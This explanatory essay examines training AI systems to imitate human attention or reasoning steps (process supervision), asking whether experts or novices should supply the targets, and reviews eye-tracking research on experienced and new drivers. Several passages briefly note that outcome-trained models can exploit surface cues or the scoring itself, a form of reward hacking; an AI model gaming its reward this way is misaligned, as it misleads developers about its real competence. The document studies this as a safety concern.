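# Choosing whose attention and reasoning an AI system should imitate when experts and novices differ

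## Supervising how a machine attends, not only what it does

Process supervision trains an artificial intelligence (AI) system on the steps of a task, such as where to look or how to reason, as well as on the result. The steps usually come from people. A developer might record where drivers look and train the system to attend to similar places, or ask readers to mark each line of a mathematical argument and train the system to produce steps they approve. The people whose attention, brain responses or reasoning the system learns to match are its reference group. The choice of reference group matters when experts and novices do a task differently. Driving is a convenient example because beginners and experienced drivers use the same roads and an eye tracker can record both.

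### Actions, outcomes and steps

The simplest way to learn from a driver is to copy what the driver does. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, describe the usual method, behaviour cloning. The developer collects N pairs of a state s (camera images, the car's speed) and the action a that the driver took in it (steering, throttle, brake). Training then looks for a policy π, a rule that turns states into actions, with the smallest average error:

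L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(π_θ(sᵢ), aᵢ)

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers and ℓ for the gap between its action and the driver's, often the squared difference. Such data don't record why the driver braked. In *AEGIS*, a study of attention and simulated driving, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point to another weakness, which is that the policy learns only from situations the expert got into. It therefore has little to go on when things go wrong in a way the expert never met.

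Outcome supervision scores the result instead of using a demonstration. For reasoning tasks, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the outcome reward as 1 if a checker accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise. In the *AEGIS* simulator, the car earns 100 points for reaching its goal and loses 100 for a collision. Such scores are easy to produce when a machine can check the result. They are also sparse, so when a drive ends in a collision, the score does not identify which earlier decision caused it.

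Process supervision scores each step and adds up the scores. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label the individual steps of mathematical solutions written by a language model, then used the labels to train a second model to grade reasoning. Step-by-step feedback is denser and locates the error. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, it is also harder to collect, and easier for a model to exploit if the developer has specified it badly. When the step is looking, the developer generally gives the model a record of where people looked in the same scene as a target, instead of a grade.

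These methods can be combined freely. *AEGIS*, for example, adds a human attention target to an outcome reward. The methods differ in how much they depend on particular people. Copying actions or attention requires a reference group, while a reward for avoiding collisions does not, although someone still has to decide what counts as a good drive.

### What gaze and brain recordings capture

Only the fovea, a small patch at the center of the retina, sees fine detail, so people move their eyes to point it at one thing after another. *No Advantage for Separating Overt and Covert Attention in Visual Search* gives the rate of these movements as about three per second. Each movement is called a saccade, and the short pause between saccades, when the viewer takes in detail, is called a fixation.

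An eye tracker films the eye and estimates where it points, and software then applies rules to those estimates to identify fixations. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2* (Hooge, Nuthmann and colleagues, 2025) cites one such rule, which requires a saccade, the rapid eye movement between fixations, to exceed 30 degrees per second and meet thresholds for acceleration and distance. Changing these settings can change the number and duration of fixations, so two laboratories could report different fixations from the same recording.

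A gaze map shows how a person's or a group's fixations are spread over a scene, with all its values summing to one. *GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) builds gaze maps for robot arms. Twenty people steered the robot by remote control while a tracker sampled their gaze 300 times a second. The researchers placed a smooth bump on the camera image at each gaze point and added up the bumps over a short window of time. They split the image into the patches that the robot's model uses, summed the bumps within each patch, and divided each sum by the total. They kept the full stream of gaze samples, so the map includes brief glances.

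A gaze map misses attention that moves without the eyes. The nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz kept his eyes on a pinhole in a darkened room and found that he could still attend to a region away from it. In *Imaging the spatiotemporal dynamics of covert attention with a pupillometric probing paradigm*, Naber, Savva and colleagues (2026) used pupil responses to track such shifts. Observers looked at the centre of a screen while a cue indicated which off-centre target to attend to. Brief flashes appeared at varying places and times, and the pupil shrank more when a flash fell where the observer was attending. In the first experiment, attention moved more than 10 degrees across the visual field and arrived roughly 280 milliseconds after the cue. The eyes strayed by less than 0.3 degrees, so a gaze map would show observers looking only at the centre of the screen.

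Researchers disagree about how much the gap between gaze and attention matters in ordinary viewing. Hooge and colleagues quote the psychologist Keith Rayner, who said that in the tasks he was discussing, attention and gaze are usually in the same place or attention moves to the next target just before gaze does. But if a driver looks at the car ahead while monitoring a parked van out of the corner of their eye, the gaze map will not show that they attended to the van. If practice makes people better at this kind of monitoring, gaze maps will understate what experts attend to.

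Brain recordings can pick up some of what gaze misses. In *In pursuit of visual attention*, participants followed a moving target that flickered 30 times a second, while electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, EEG) measured the brain's response at that frequency. The response weakened when participants also had to attend to the periphery, though only briefly and early in the trial. However, Naber and colleagues note that attention maps from EEG and brain scanners lack either precise timing or spatial detail.

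They are also noisy, which affects the choice of people. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap of ways neuroscience might make AI safer, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) recommend recording a small number of subjects for at least tens of hours each, ideally hundreds. A reference group chosen this way might be a handful of people, so each person's peculiarities would have a large effect.

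Mineault and colleagues call training on such data brain-informed process supervision. When they wrote, they knew of no clear demonstration directly relevant to safety. They cite a null result from an attempt to fine-tune language models on brain scans of people making moral decisions, and suspect the attempt had too little data. Xiao, Du and Lin (2026) later had more success in *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning*. They used scans of people doing deductive reasoning to steer and fine-tune ten language models, which raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points. Most work on attention still uses gaze, which is far easier to record than brain activity.

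### The training objective

Pani and colleagues use what has become the common recipe. The model has an attention map S, which gives each patch of the image a share of the model's attention, and the shares sum to one. The people have a gaze map G over the same patches. Training minimises

L = L_task + λ · D(G‖S), where D(G‖S) = Σⱼ Gⱼ ln(Gⱼ / Sⱼ)

L_task is the loss the model would have had anyway, such as the error in its predicted movements. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two maps agree and grows as they become more different. It grows fastest when the model gives almost no attention to a place where people looked a lot. The weight λ sets how much agreement with people counts relative to the task loss. The eye tracker is needed only during training, because the trained model works from its ordinary inputs.

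Researchers vary the details of this method. *FocusDrive* (2026) trains a driving model to produce a gaze map along with a written explanation, and adds a second measure of mismatch to the divergence. For models that read charts, *ChartGaze* (2025) replaces the divergence with a squared error that gives the most weight to the areas people looked at most. Zhuang and colleagues set the weight at 0.05 and apply the human target only during the first 500 steps of training, after which the car can revise its attention by trial and error.

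The weight needs care. On six robot tasks Pani and colleagues measured an average success rate of 59.5% with no gaze term and 73.5% with λ at 0.001. At 0.01 the rate was 58.0%, slightly below where it started, and at 10 it fell to 38.0%. Too strong a pull towards human gaze evidently crowds out the task. (The figures do not carry over from one project to another, because task losses come in different sizes.)

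A small example shows what the choice of people does to this objective. Suppose a street scene has two regions, a parked van and the car ahead. The van is a latent hazard, a danger not yet visible, because a pedestrian may step out from behind it. Let the expert drivers' gaze map be (0.7, 0.3), with the van first, the novices' map (0.1, 0.9), and the model's current attention (0.4, 0.6). The divergences are

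experts: 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.6) ≈ 0.392 − 0.208 ≈ 0.18

novices: 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) ≈ −0.139 + 0.365 ≈ 0.23

The model is a little closer to the experts, but the size of each divergence matters less than which way the model's attention must shift to reduce it. The model must give the van more than 0.4 of its attention to shrink the first divergence and less than 0.4 to shrink the second.

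We can also calculate how strongly each group influences the van's score. Attention shares normally come from a softmax, a function that turns raw scores into positive shares that sum to one. The slope of the divergence with respect to a region's raw score is then the model's share minus the human share. For the van, the slope is 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3 with the experts as target and 0.4 − 0.1 = +0.3 with the novices. Training moves the score against the slope, so the expert target raises the van's score and the novice target lowers it equally strongly.

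If a developer pools equal numbers of experts and novices instead of choosing between them, the pooled map is (0.4, 0.6), which is already the model's own map. The gaze term would then not change the model's attention, which would still match neither group.

To even out individual differences, Zhuang and colleagues pooled data from 20 drivers and trained a network to predict what they call the "general pattern" of human attention. They then used its predictions as the target. Their introduction cites experienced drivers' ability to attend to what matters and ignore what merely stands out. The 20 drivers were 24 years old on average and had held a licence for an average of 4.9 years, with a standard deviation of 3.9, so the pool very likely included some fairly new drivers. The training objective would not reflect their inexperience, because any map that sums to one can serve as G, whoever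 supplied it.

### Why the approach appeals to people working on AI safety

A system trained only on outcomes can get the right answer for a wrong reason. Mineault and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels a cow on sand as a camel because it has learned to rely on the background. The background is a good clue in ordinary photographs, so testing on them would not expose the mistake. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) describes the same problem in language models, which can learn from outcome rewards to exploit memorised patterns and surface cues unrelated to correct reasoning. A driving system could similarly learn to slow near parked vans only because the vans in its training data stood in slow streets, and its record would look good until it encountered a van parked on a fast road.

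Supervising the process seems to offer protection, because the developer can reward attention to the cow, or to the gap behind the van. Lightman and colleagues argue that process supervision is more likely to produce reasoning that people can interpret, since it encourages the model to follow a method that people endorse. It also rewards that method directly, whereas outcome supervision uses results as a proxy for good behaviour and may in the worst case train a model to exploit the scoring. Mineault and colleagues add a reason to use gaze and brain data as well as written steps, which is that people cannot always explain how they do something, such as avoiding accidents while driving.

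The case for supervising process as well as outcome is stronger for mathematics than for visual attention. Anyone who checks whether a line of algebra follows from the previous one can correct a grader's mistake, but there is no comparable check on a fixation. Whether a driver should have looked at a van for half a second or a full second is a matter of judgement, and in practice that judgement is made by choosing which driver to imitate. Lightman and colleagues say it is unknown how far their results extend beyond mathematics. A method "endorsed by humans" has also been endorsed only by particular people, and others may disagree with them.

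### Which people, and which of their traits

Mineault and colleagues consider the most ambitious version of this problem, copying a whole mind. Humans wage war, favour their own groups and fall for manipulation, and a faithful copy of a human brain would inherit these tendencies. They think that copying even an exemplary mind, "say, Gandhi", would still raise hard questions about identity, values and consciousness, and they quote Descartes's remark that the greatest minds are capable of the greatest vices.

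They would copy selected human traits, including robust perception, the capacity to cooperate, and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others think and want), and leave out the known failings. Defined safety goals and evidence would guide the selection. This seems right, and a gaze map is much less to copy than a mind, but the proposal settles only which traits to copy. Robust perception still has to be recorded from somebody, and if people have it in different degrees or forms, the developer still has to choose among them.

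The natural choice is the people who are best at the task. Spelled out, the reasoning runs:

1. Experts attend differently from novices, in stable ways.
2. We can tell who the experts are.
3. Their standard of correctness is the one we want.
4. Their way of attending is part of why they do better.
5. What helps them helps a machine.

Therefore we should train the machine on experts.

Each step can fail even when the others hold. Researchers have measured differences between new and experienced drivers, but a difference that appears on some kinds of road and not others would make a poor training target. Experts are easy to identify in chess because players compete often and games have clear results. Identifying expert drivers is harder because crashes are rare, so developers are tempted to use years of driving as a proxy for skill. Even undoubted experts may be skilled at a different task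 from the one the system needs to do. A rally driver and a school-bus driver can both be excellent yet disagree about how much room to leave a parked van, and a system trained on either learns that driver's answer.

The fourth premise is a causal claim. Suppose experienced drivers look at the van more often and also drive past it more slowly, but only the lower speed prevents the crash. Their gaze would then be a real sign of expertise, but copying it would not help. The conclusion is also only that experts are better to imitate than novices, which leaves open whether imitating humans at all is better than training on outcomes alone.

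The last premise is that attending as a human does helps a machine perform better, even though the two see differently. People move their eyes because the fovea, which provides sharp vision, covers only a small part of a scene. A camera captures its whole picture at once, so a gaze habit that helps a driver might not help a machine. *Gaze-VLM* (2025), which studies models that interpret first-person video, states that aligning a model's attention with human gaze "leads to better task performance". As support, it reports that gaze training raised the share of the model's ten most attended patches that fell within the human gaze map from 42% to 68%. The training therefore moved the model's attention towards the human pattern. Performance improved as well, but the overlap figure does not show whether the shift in attention caused the improvement.

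## How experienced and new drivers look at the road

Training a driving system on experts' gaze makes sense only if experts look at the road differently from novices, and consistently enough that a second group of experts would look at it in much the same way. Researchers have looked for such a difference since at least 1972, when Mourant and Rockwell recorded the eye movements of four experienced drivers and six learners on real roads. The experienced drivers searched more widely from left to right, and the learners searched more widely up and down.

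A sample of ten drivers is too small to settle the question, and many later studies were not much larger. Robbins and Chapman (2019) therefore set out to combine the studies in *How does drivers' visual search change as a function of experience?* Their searches found 235 studies, of which 18 met their criteria. These 18 included 320 experienced and 318 new drivers, and 13 of them reported enough figures to pool on at least one measure.

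Robbins and Chapman defined new drivers as learners and people who had passed their test no more than three years earlier. They chose three years because British drivers with less experience than that have more than their share of reported crashes. They admit that the cut-off is "rather arbitrary", since some research finds that crash risk falls fastest in the first six months. Their overall results did not change under a stricter definition, with new drivers under one year and experienced drivers over five. Most of the studies compared people far from the cut-off on either side, often drivers with several years' experience and drivers with a few months'. The review therefore provides little evidence on whether someone with four years' experience looks at the road differently from someone with two, which is the sort of difference a developer would find in a mixed pool like the one behind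 *AEGIS*.

### Averages over the whole scene

Robbins and Chapman compared how long fixations last, how many a driver makes, and how widely they are spread horizontally and vertically. Spread is usually the standard deviation of the fixations' positions. For fixations at horizontal positions x₁ to xₙ with mean x̄,

horizontal spread = √[(1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²]

Some laboratories measure this in degrees and others in pixels, on screens of different widths. To make the results comparable, the reviewers divided each difference between the groups by the standard deviation among drivers. A standardised difference of 1 means the two group averages are one standard deviation apart. In the table, a positive difference means a higher figure for experienced drivers, and p is the probability of a difference at least this large if experience had no effect.

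| Measure | Studies pooled | Standardised difference (95% interval) | p | Studies that could not be pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal spread | 8 | 0.29 to 2.05 | .009 | Six found no difference; one found experienced drivers wider |
| Vertical spread | 8 | −0.68 to 0.12 | .17 | Three found no difference; two found new drivers wider |
| Fixation duration | 8 | −0.44 to 0.03 | .09 | Two found longer fixations in new drivers |
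| Number of fixations | 5 | −0.13 to 0.46 | .27 | Two found no difference |

Only the interval for horizontal spread excludes zero. Its midpoint is large, about 1.2 standard deviations, but the interval is so wide that the true difference could be modest or very large. A 2020 review, *The Role of Eye Tracking Technology in Assessing Older Driver Safety*, cites these results as a reason to doubt that experienced and inexperienced drivers differ in major ways.

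That may go too far for fixation duration. The pooled interval only just includes zero, new drivers had longer fixations in both unpooled studies, and the difference was significant in the studies where people drove instead of watching a screen. Horizontal spread has the opposite pattern, with a difference in the pooled studies but not in most of the others.

The main weakness of the positive result is the studies left out of it. Robbins and Chapman could not pool seven of the fifteen studies that measured horizontal spread, because those seven lacked usable figures. Six of the seven found no significant difference, and together they had 239 drivers, against 297 in the eight pooled studies. A null result from a study with nine drivers per group proves little. But researchers who find no difference may be less likely to report full figures, and in that case the pooled estimate is too high.

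The estimate also depends partly on unusual drivers. One of the pooled studies included police pursuit drivers, and another compared driving instructors with learners. Without these two studies, the interval ran from 0.01 to 2.22, so the difference remained barely significant.

The studies are also less independent than their number suggests. Many come from the University of Nottingham, where both reviewers worked, and Chapman co-wrote a substantial proportion of them. For that reason, Chapman took no part in selecting or appraising the studies, and removing Chapman's work did not change the overall result on any measure. There were too few studies for a formal test of publication bias.

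### Driving and watching

The difference in horizontal spread was significant in simulators and on the road (0.02 to 3.36) but not with pictures and film (−0.26 to 1.55). Each of these estimates rests on four studies, and they did not differ significantly when Robbins and Chapman compared them directly (p = .28), so the results don't establish that film hides the difference.

Still, the setting probably matters, because a narrow screen leaves drivers little room to search widely. In *Are experienced drivers more likely than novice drivers to benefit from driving simulations*, Alberti, Shahar and Crundall (2014) gave 20 new and 20 experienced drivers narrow and wide views in a simulator. Only the experienced drivers used the extra width when identifying hazards.

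Mackenzie and Harris (2016), in *A Link Between Attentional Function, Effective Eye Movements, and Driving Ability*, distinguish two explanations for new drivers' narrow search. New drivers may not know which places could be dangerous, or steering and braking may use up the attention they would need to look there. Both can be true. Mackenzie and Harris had shown earlier that people scan the road less when driving than when watching comparable film, which fits the second explanation because someone watching a film has no car to control.

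To test this further, Mackenzie and Harris gave 25 drivers two attention tasks: tracking five of ten moving circles, and steering a circle clear of others. Drivers who did better on these tasks also scanned more of the road in a simulator and made fewer driving errors. Mackenzie and Harris describe the group as similar in experience, but time since licensing averaged 4.3 years with a standard deviation of 5.7, so experience may account for some of the link. If spare attention is a large part of the difference between experienced and new drivers, a wide search is partly a sign that driving has become easy, which makes it a weaker guide for developers deciding where a car should look.

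### Looking where a danger might appear

Horizontal spread has a more basic limitation as a training target, because it does not measure what people look at. Fixations at 10 degrees left, straight ahead and 10 degrees right have a spread of about 8 degrees whether the object on the right is a parked van or a shop window. Robbins and Chapman also averaged each study's figures over different kinds of road, and they left out measures of looking at particular places because researchers categorise those places so differently. If experience mainly teaches people when and where to look, these choices would hide much of its effect.

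Crundall and Underwood (1998), in *Effects of experience and processing demands on visual information acquisition in drivers*, recorded eye movements during a 20-minute drive on various roads. Their 16 experienced drivers had been driving for nine years on average and their 16 new drivers for two months. The experienced drivers adapted their visual search to the complexity of the road, while the new drivers' strategies were too inflexible to meet the changing demands. The same 32 people were part of a larger group that watched filmed hazards in another experiment, in which new and experienced drivers did not differ in the horizontal spread of their eye movements. This is some evidence that driving on real roads reveals a difference that watching film does not.

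Drivers who adapt to the road may still not look at the right things. Pradhan, Hammel and colleagues (2003), in *The Use of Eye Movements to Evaluate the Effects of Driver Age*, tested this more directly by deciding in advance which places mattered. They ran 72 people through 16 risky scenarios in a simulator: 24 new drivers aged 16 or 17, 24 experienced drivers aged 19 to 29, and 24 aged 60 to 75. In one scenario, a truck parked just before a pedestrian crossing hid anyone about to step out. The researchers recorded whether drivers looked at the truck's front edge as they passed. No pedestrian ever appeared, because the researchers feared that seeing one would make drivers unusually watchful.

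Across the six reported scenarios, new drivers showed they had recognised the risk 26% of the time, the younger experienced drivers 40% and the older drivers 70%. The figures for looking at the truck by the crossing were 9.5%, 28.6% and 57.1%.

The type of scenario also made a difference. In three scenarios, drivers had to look at the edge of a truck that could be hiding someone, and the averages were 9% for new drivers, 28% for the younger experienced drivers and 59% for the older ones. In two others, a pedestrian at a junction or a sign warning of a stop ahead was in plain view, and the averages were 45%, 51% and 81%. The two younger groups were therefore close when the clue was visible and further apart when drivers had to think of something unseen.

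The numbers are small, and no single scenario reliably separated the two younger groups. The evidence for a difference is that the experienced group did better on all seven measures, two of which recorded stopping rather than looking. If the measures were independent, chance alone would produce this result one time in 128. But the same people produced all seven results, so a few unusually careful drivers could have skewed them all.

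Borowsky, Shinar and Oron-Gilad (2007), in *Age, Skill, and Hazard Perception in Driving*, found a similar tendency when they showed six film clips to 21 new drivers, 19 drivers with about seven years' experience and 16 older drivers with nearly forty. As a side road came into view on the right, the new drivers' gaze averaged 0.34 degrees to the right of the road's centre, compared with 1.33 degrees for the experienced drivers and 2.11 for the older drivers. Another clip with a junction gave similar results. The gap between new and experienced drivers is about the size of the eye tracker's nominal error, so it is meaningful as a group average but of little use for interpreting any one glance. It would also barely affect a measure of how widely someone searched over a whole drive.

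Individual drivers make these looks more often as they gain practice. Pradhan, Simons-Morton and colleagues (2011), in *Hazard Perception and Distraction in Novice Drivers*, tested 42 newly licensed teenagers on a test track and again a year later. When a parked van hid a person walking round it, 11% looked for that person in the first test and 37% in the second. When the van hid a stop sign, the proportion who looked at the sign rose from 50% to 78%. In both scenarios the drivers were also reading out digits from the odometer. The researchers also tested one parent of each teenager, and after a year most of the gaps between the generations had closed. During a phone call, however, none of the teenagers looked towards a stuffed dog hidden by the van in the second test, and only 9% of the parents did. Coders used video, without an eye tracker, to judge where drivers looked.

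*Self-explaining roads* (Theeuwes, 2021) explains such habits as statistical learning, in which people learn, without trying, where things tend to appear. A driver who has met many cyclists on cycle paths looks there first. This makes search fast in familiar surroundings, but drivers can miss road users who appear elsewhere. Theeuwes describes a field study in Finland, Sweden and Denmark in which drivers entering roundabouts turned their heads mainly to the left, where traffic normally came from. They often did not turn towards a cyclist approaching from the right, and those who did not look right typically failed to give way.

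These habits therefore depend partly on the traffic in which people learned them. *Effects of mobile phone-related distraction on driving performance at roundabouts* (2024) found that drivers who had held a licence for longer looked more often at the left window and mirror, a habit they would have to reverse in a country that drives on the other side. Where people look also depends on the vehicle. *Eyes on the Road* (2026), a comparison of gaze in Indian city traffic, cites an earlier finding that motorcyclists in towns made nearly twice as many fixations per unit of time as car drivers, although the two groups were similar on highways.

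### Age or experience

Most people learn to drive when young, so a comparison of new and experienced drivers is usually also a comparison of younger and older people. In *The neural basis of hazard perception differences between novice and experienced drivers* (Gharib, Zare-Sadeghi and colleagues, 2020), men lay in a brain scanner and pressed a button when they saw a hazard developing in film of Tehran traffic. The 16 experienced drivers responded after 1.3 seconds on average and missed 11% of the hazards, while the 15 new drivers took 3.6 seconds and missed 40%. The experienced drivers also showed more activity in several brain regions, including visual areas at the back of the brain. However, their average age was 41, while the new drivers' was 22. A developer who trained a model on the difference between the two groups' brain responses could not tell how much of it came from driving experience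 and how much from age.

Other comparisons control better for age. The test-track teenagers were only a year older on their second visit, so ageing is less likely to explain the change, though 17-year-olds do mature somewhat in a year. *A hazard perception test for novice drivers* (2011) reports that new drivers responded more slowly than experienced drivers of about the same age in a test using North American film. Robbins and Chapman also cite reviews from the United States and Canada in which crash rates fell with experience at every age. Together, these findings make it likely that experience has an effect separate from age.

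Age may also affect how drivers look at the road. In the simulator study by Pradhan, Hammel and colleagues, drivers over 60 looked at risky places far more often than drivers in their twenties, yet the researchers report nearly the same fatality rate for older drivers as for those aged 20 to 25. They suggest that older drivers look more carefully to make up for slower reactions and poorer vision. If so, the drivers who look at risky places most are partly compensating for limits that a machine may not have. *Pilot Study on Gaze Characteristics of Older Drivers While Watching Driving Movies* (2024) found no significant difference in horizontal gaze position between older and middle-aged drivers, although their vertical gaze did differ. Decades of extra driving may add little to horizontal search, or ageing may cancel out what they add.

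### Seeing a danger and judging it

A driver can look straight at a danger without recognising it. In an ordinary hazard perception test, people press a button when they notice a danger developing in filmed or simulated traffic. Someone who never looked and someone who looked but saw no threat get the same score. With an eye tracker, researchers can split the response time into two parts:

response time = time to first fixation + time from fixation to response

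The time to first fixation, from when a hazard appears to when the driver looks at it, measures detection. The rest of the response time covers appraisal, which is judging that the hazard is dangerous, and pressing the button.

In *The development of hazard perception*, Huestegge, Skottke and colleagues (2010) showed photographs of traffic to 20 experienced and 20 inexperienced drivers to separate looking at a hazard from judging it. The inexperienced drivers looked at the hazards just as soon as the experienced ones but took longer to respond afterwards. On this evidence, they lacked judgement, and a developer who copied only the experts' first looks would have gained nothing over copying the novices'.

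Malone and Brünken, in *Detection or Appraisal*, got a different result with moving scenes. They showed 32 animated scenarios to 22 experienced drivers and 15 learners. The experienced drivers fixated on more of the hazards, and did so sooner. The difference in number was greatest for implicit hazards, which call for slowing down but pose no immediate threat. After fixating on a hazard, the experienced drivers were more likely than the learners to respond to it, but they didn't respond faster.

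Malone and Brünken suggest that visual search matters only when the scene moves. This is plausible, because everything in a photograph is visible from the start, whereas a hazard in traffic may appear while the driver is looking elsewhere. However, they did not show the same scenes in both forms, so differences between the scenes or the drivers could also explain the results. New drivers showed a weakness in appraisal in both experiments, responding slowly to photographs and sometimes failing to respond to animations.

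Borowsky and colleagues also found that new drivers looked at the hazards in plain view. When a danger was immediate, new, experienced and older drivers pressed the button equally fast. They differed over dangers that never materialised. After a staged hazard in a clip, new drivers responded to 9.5% of these events, compared with 27.4% for experienced drivers and 26.3% for older ones. Before the staged hazard, the rates were much closer, at 10.7%, 11.8% and 17.2%. Perhaps the new drivers thought the staged hazard was the point of the film and relaxed once it had passed. They may also have had a higher response threshold, needing more evidence of danger before pressing, even if they could tell danger from safety equally well.

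At least one summary of hazard perception research does not place new drivers behind experienced ones. In *Driving Hazard Perception Components*, Habibzadeh, Yarmohammadian and Sadeghi-Bazargani (2023) pooled scores from many studies and found averages of 3.26 for experienced drivers and 3.42 for beginners, with intervals that overlap almost entirely. They estimated that nearly 90% of the variation in results reflected real differences between studies, so the two averages are a poor guide to how the groups compare on any particular test.

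According to the research reviewed in *Eyes on the Road*, experienced drivers often notice hazards out of the corner of the eye, so even the first fixation is an imperfect sign of detection.

### Which differences a developer could use

Looking towards latent hazards is the best candidate for a training target. Experienced drivers do it more than new drivers in a simulator, on film and on a test track, and the same people do it more over the course of a year. The evidence for a difference is fairly firm, but its size is uncertain and depends on the scene. Adapting visual search to the type of road is also promising, though the best direct evidence is a single drive by 32 people. A developer could capture this adaptation by recording experienced drivers on every kind of road where the system will operate, without needing a special measure.

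Horizontal spread is a poor target even if the difference is real, because a model could match the experts' figure by attending to shopfronts on both sides of the street. Experts and novices do not differ reliably in vertical spread or number of fixations, so neither measure gives the model a difference to copy. Fixation duration is harder to handle. A gaze map built from a continuous stream of samples gives more weight to places where people looked for longer, so it includes any difference in duration whether or not the developer wants it.

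A gaze map also leaves out the order in which people looked. *Effects of Cognitive, Simulator, and Real-World Training on Novice Driver Gaze Behaviour* (2026) treats that order as part of search strategy, distinct from where and how long people looked. The map also doesn't show how people judged what they saw, so to teach a system how experienced drivers judge a hazard, a developer would need their responses as well as their gaze.

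Averaging gaze across drivers also dilutes attention to a hazard that many of them miss. In the simulator scenarios with a truck that could be hiding someone, the younger experienced drivers looked at the truck's edge in 28% of cases, compared with 9% for new drivers. Suppose that drivers who look there give the edge 0.3 of their gaze during the approach, and that the rest give it none. The averaged map then assigns the edge 0.28 × 0.3 ≈ 0.08 for the experienced group and 0.09 × 0.3 ≈ 0.03 for the new drivers. The experienced target is about three times as high, but a model that matched it would still give the edge less than a tenth of its attention. The developer could raise the figure by keeping only the recordings in which the driver looked at the edge, but the target would then depend on the developer's own view of where a good driver looks, and recordings of new drivers who happened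 to look there would be kept too.

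## Who counts as an expert

Most of the driving studies sorted people by how long they had held a licence. A developer who wants an AI system to imitate good drivers needs to know whether people who have held a licence for a long time drive well. Researchers and employers also identify experts by special training, the opinion of other experts, test scores, and real-world results such as crashes or confirmed diagnoses. These criteria often select different people, so the choice between them matters.

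### Criteria in use

Researchers often measure driving experience by time since passing a driving test, mainly because it is easy to establish. Robbins and Chapman note that many drivers cannot say accurately how far they have driven, and that people who drive more can have more crashes because they spend more time on the road. They found no single objective measure that separates new from experienced drivers, and their three-year cutoff is one of several in use.

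Driving studies draw the line between novices and experienced drivers in different places. *A First Step toward the Understanding of Implicit Learning of Hazard Anticipation* (Tagliabue, Gianfranchi and Sarlo, 2017) lists several definitions of a novice. In a British study of police drivers, the novices had 2.9 years' experience on average and drove less than 2,000 miles a year. But in *Skin Conductance Responses of Learner and Licensed Drivers* (Chirles, Ehsani and colleagues, 2021), which recruited people in Baltimore, the more experienced group had held a licence for only 2.7 years on average. The novices in *Prediction and perception of hazards in professional drivers* (Crundall and Kroll, 2018) had been driving for an average of 16.5 years. They were firefighters who had not yet completed the course for driving a fire engine to emergencies.

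Long practice can also leave people worse at part of a task. *Drivers’ Visual Search Behavior Toward Vulnerable Road Users at Junctions* describes an experiment in which people watched film of a car stopping at a junction and pressed a button when they thought it was safe to pull out. Experienced drivers looked at oncoming motorcycles much more briefly than novices, and more briefly than drivers who also rode motorcycles. The experimenters suggested that the experienced drivers looked away before realising they were looking at a motorcycle, and regarded the drivers who also rode as the "gold standard". If the experimenters were right, a developer who chose people by their years of driving would have copied a bad habit that the novices lacked.

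Police officers, driving instructors and fire-engine drivers can be counted as experts because of their special training. Robbins and Chapman place police drivers and instructors among the most skilful on the road, and mention that the handbooks for both groups stress scanning the surroundings. Police drivers may therefore search widely just because they were taught to. Their wide search shows that the training worked, but whether the advice was good still has to be checked.

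Skill at one task does not necessarily carry over to another. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Grigorian and colleagues, 2019) cites experiments in which radiologists were no better than laypeople at finding the character Waldo in crowded pictures.

Waite and colleagues say that people usually infer a radiologist's expertise from job title, training and years of experience, because accuracy is hard to measure. Peers then decide what counts as a mistake. The often-quoted figure that radiologists misread about a third of images containing an abnormality comes from comparing their readings with a consensus of experts, so a radiologist who correctly reported something the panel had missed would score worse for it.

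### Fire-engine drivers who crash and those who don't

Crundall and Kroll compared experience, test scores and results in one group of people. They asked 43 experienced fire-engine drivers to report every collision they could recall, at work or in their own cars. Each collision scored one to three points for severity and one to three for blame, so one that caused more than £200 of damage and was partly the driver's fault would score four. The 23 drivers with scores at or below the median formed the low-risk group and reported an average of 0.56 collisions each, compared with 2.85 for the 20 high-risk drivers. They also recruited 21 of the firefighter novices and 20 ordinary drivers of similar age.

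Everyone took two tests using film shot from fire engines on training runs with lights and sirens. In the first, an ordinary push-button hazard perception test, the firefighters responded after 1.58 seconds on average and the ordinary drivers after 1.74, but the three groups of firefighters did not differ reliably from each other. In the second, the film stopped just as a hazard began to develop, and viewers chose what would happen next from four options. Low-risk drivers were right 73.0% of the time. High-risk drivers were right 65.3% of the time, about the same as the novices.

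A developer who selected drivers by years of service would therefore have included the high-risk drivers, and one who selected them by button presses would have had no reason to exclude the novices. Surgical researchers have likewise defined skill by a score on a simulator, and how well that score identifies experts depends on how well the test measures surgical skill.

The button test may have failed because it mixes seeing a hazard with deciding to report it. Experienced firefighters looked at 91% of the hazards and responded to 80%, while novices looked at 85% and responded to 85%. Crundall and Kroll suggest that the experienced drivers had a higher response threshold, thinking "It may be a hazard, but I could handle it". The prediction test doesn't require that decision. In that test, the low-risk drivers also watched the clue to the coming hazard more closely, with their last look at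 it ending nearer to when the film stopped.

Collision history seems the most direct criterion, since avoiding collisions is much of what people want from a driver, but it is noisy. Crundall and Kroll point out that some drivers classed as low-risk may have been dangerous but lucky, or may have kept quiet about collisions, and that some classed as high-risk may have improved since theirs. If collisions occur independently, a driver whose habits lead to one every ten years on average has a probability of e⁻¹, or about 37%, of having a clean record over any ten years by chance alone.

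The score also covered a whole driving history, so people who had driven further had more chances to add to it. The high-risk group admitted to more deliberate violations as well as more errors, and a driver who crashes because of speeding may still look in the right places.

### The police drivers

Crundall, Chapman and colleagues (2003), in *Eye movements and hazard perception in police pursuit and emergency response driving*, compared police drivers with novices and with a control group of civilians similar to the police in age and driving experience. The control group makes it possible to separate the effects of police training and work from those of driving experience. All three groups watched film from police cars during pursuits, emergency responses and ordinary drives. The researchers recorded how hazardous people judged the scenes to be, where they looked, and their skin conductance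 responses, which are brief rises in the skin's electrical conductance when a person becomes aroused and sweats slightly.

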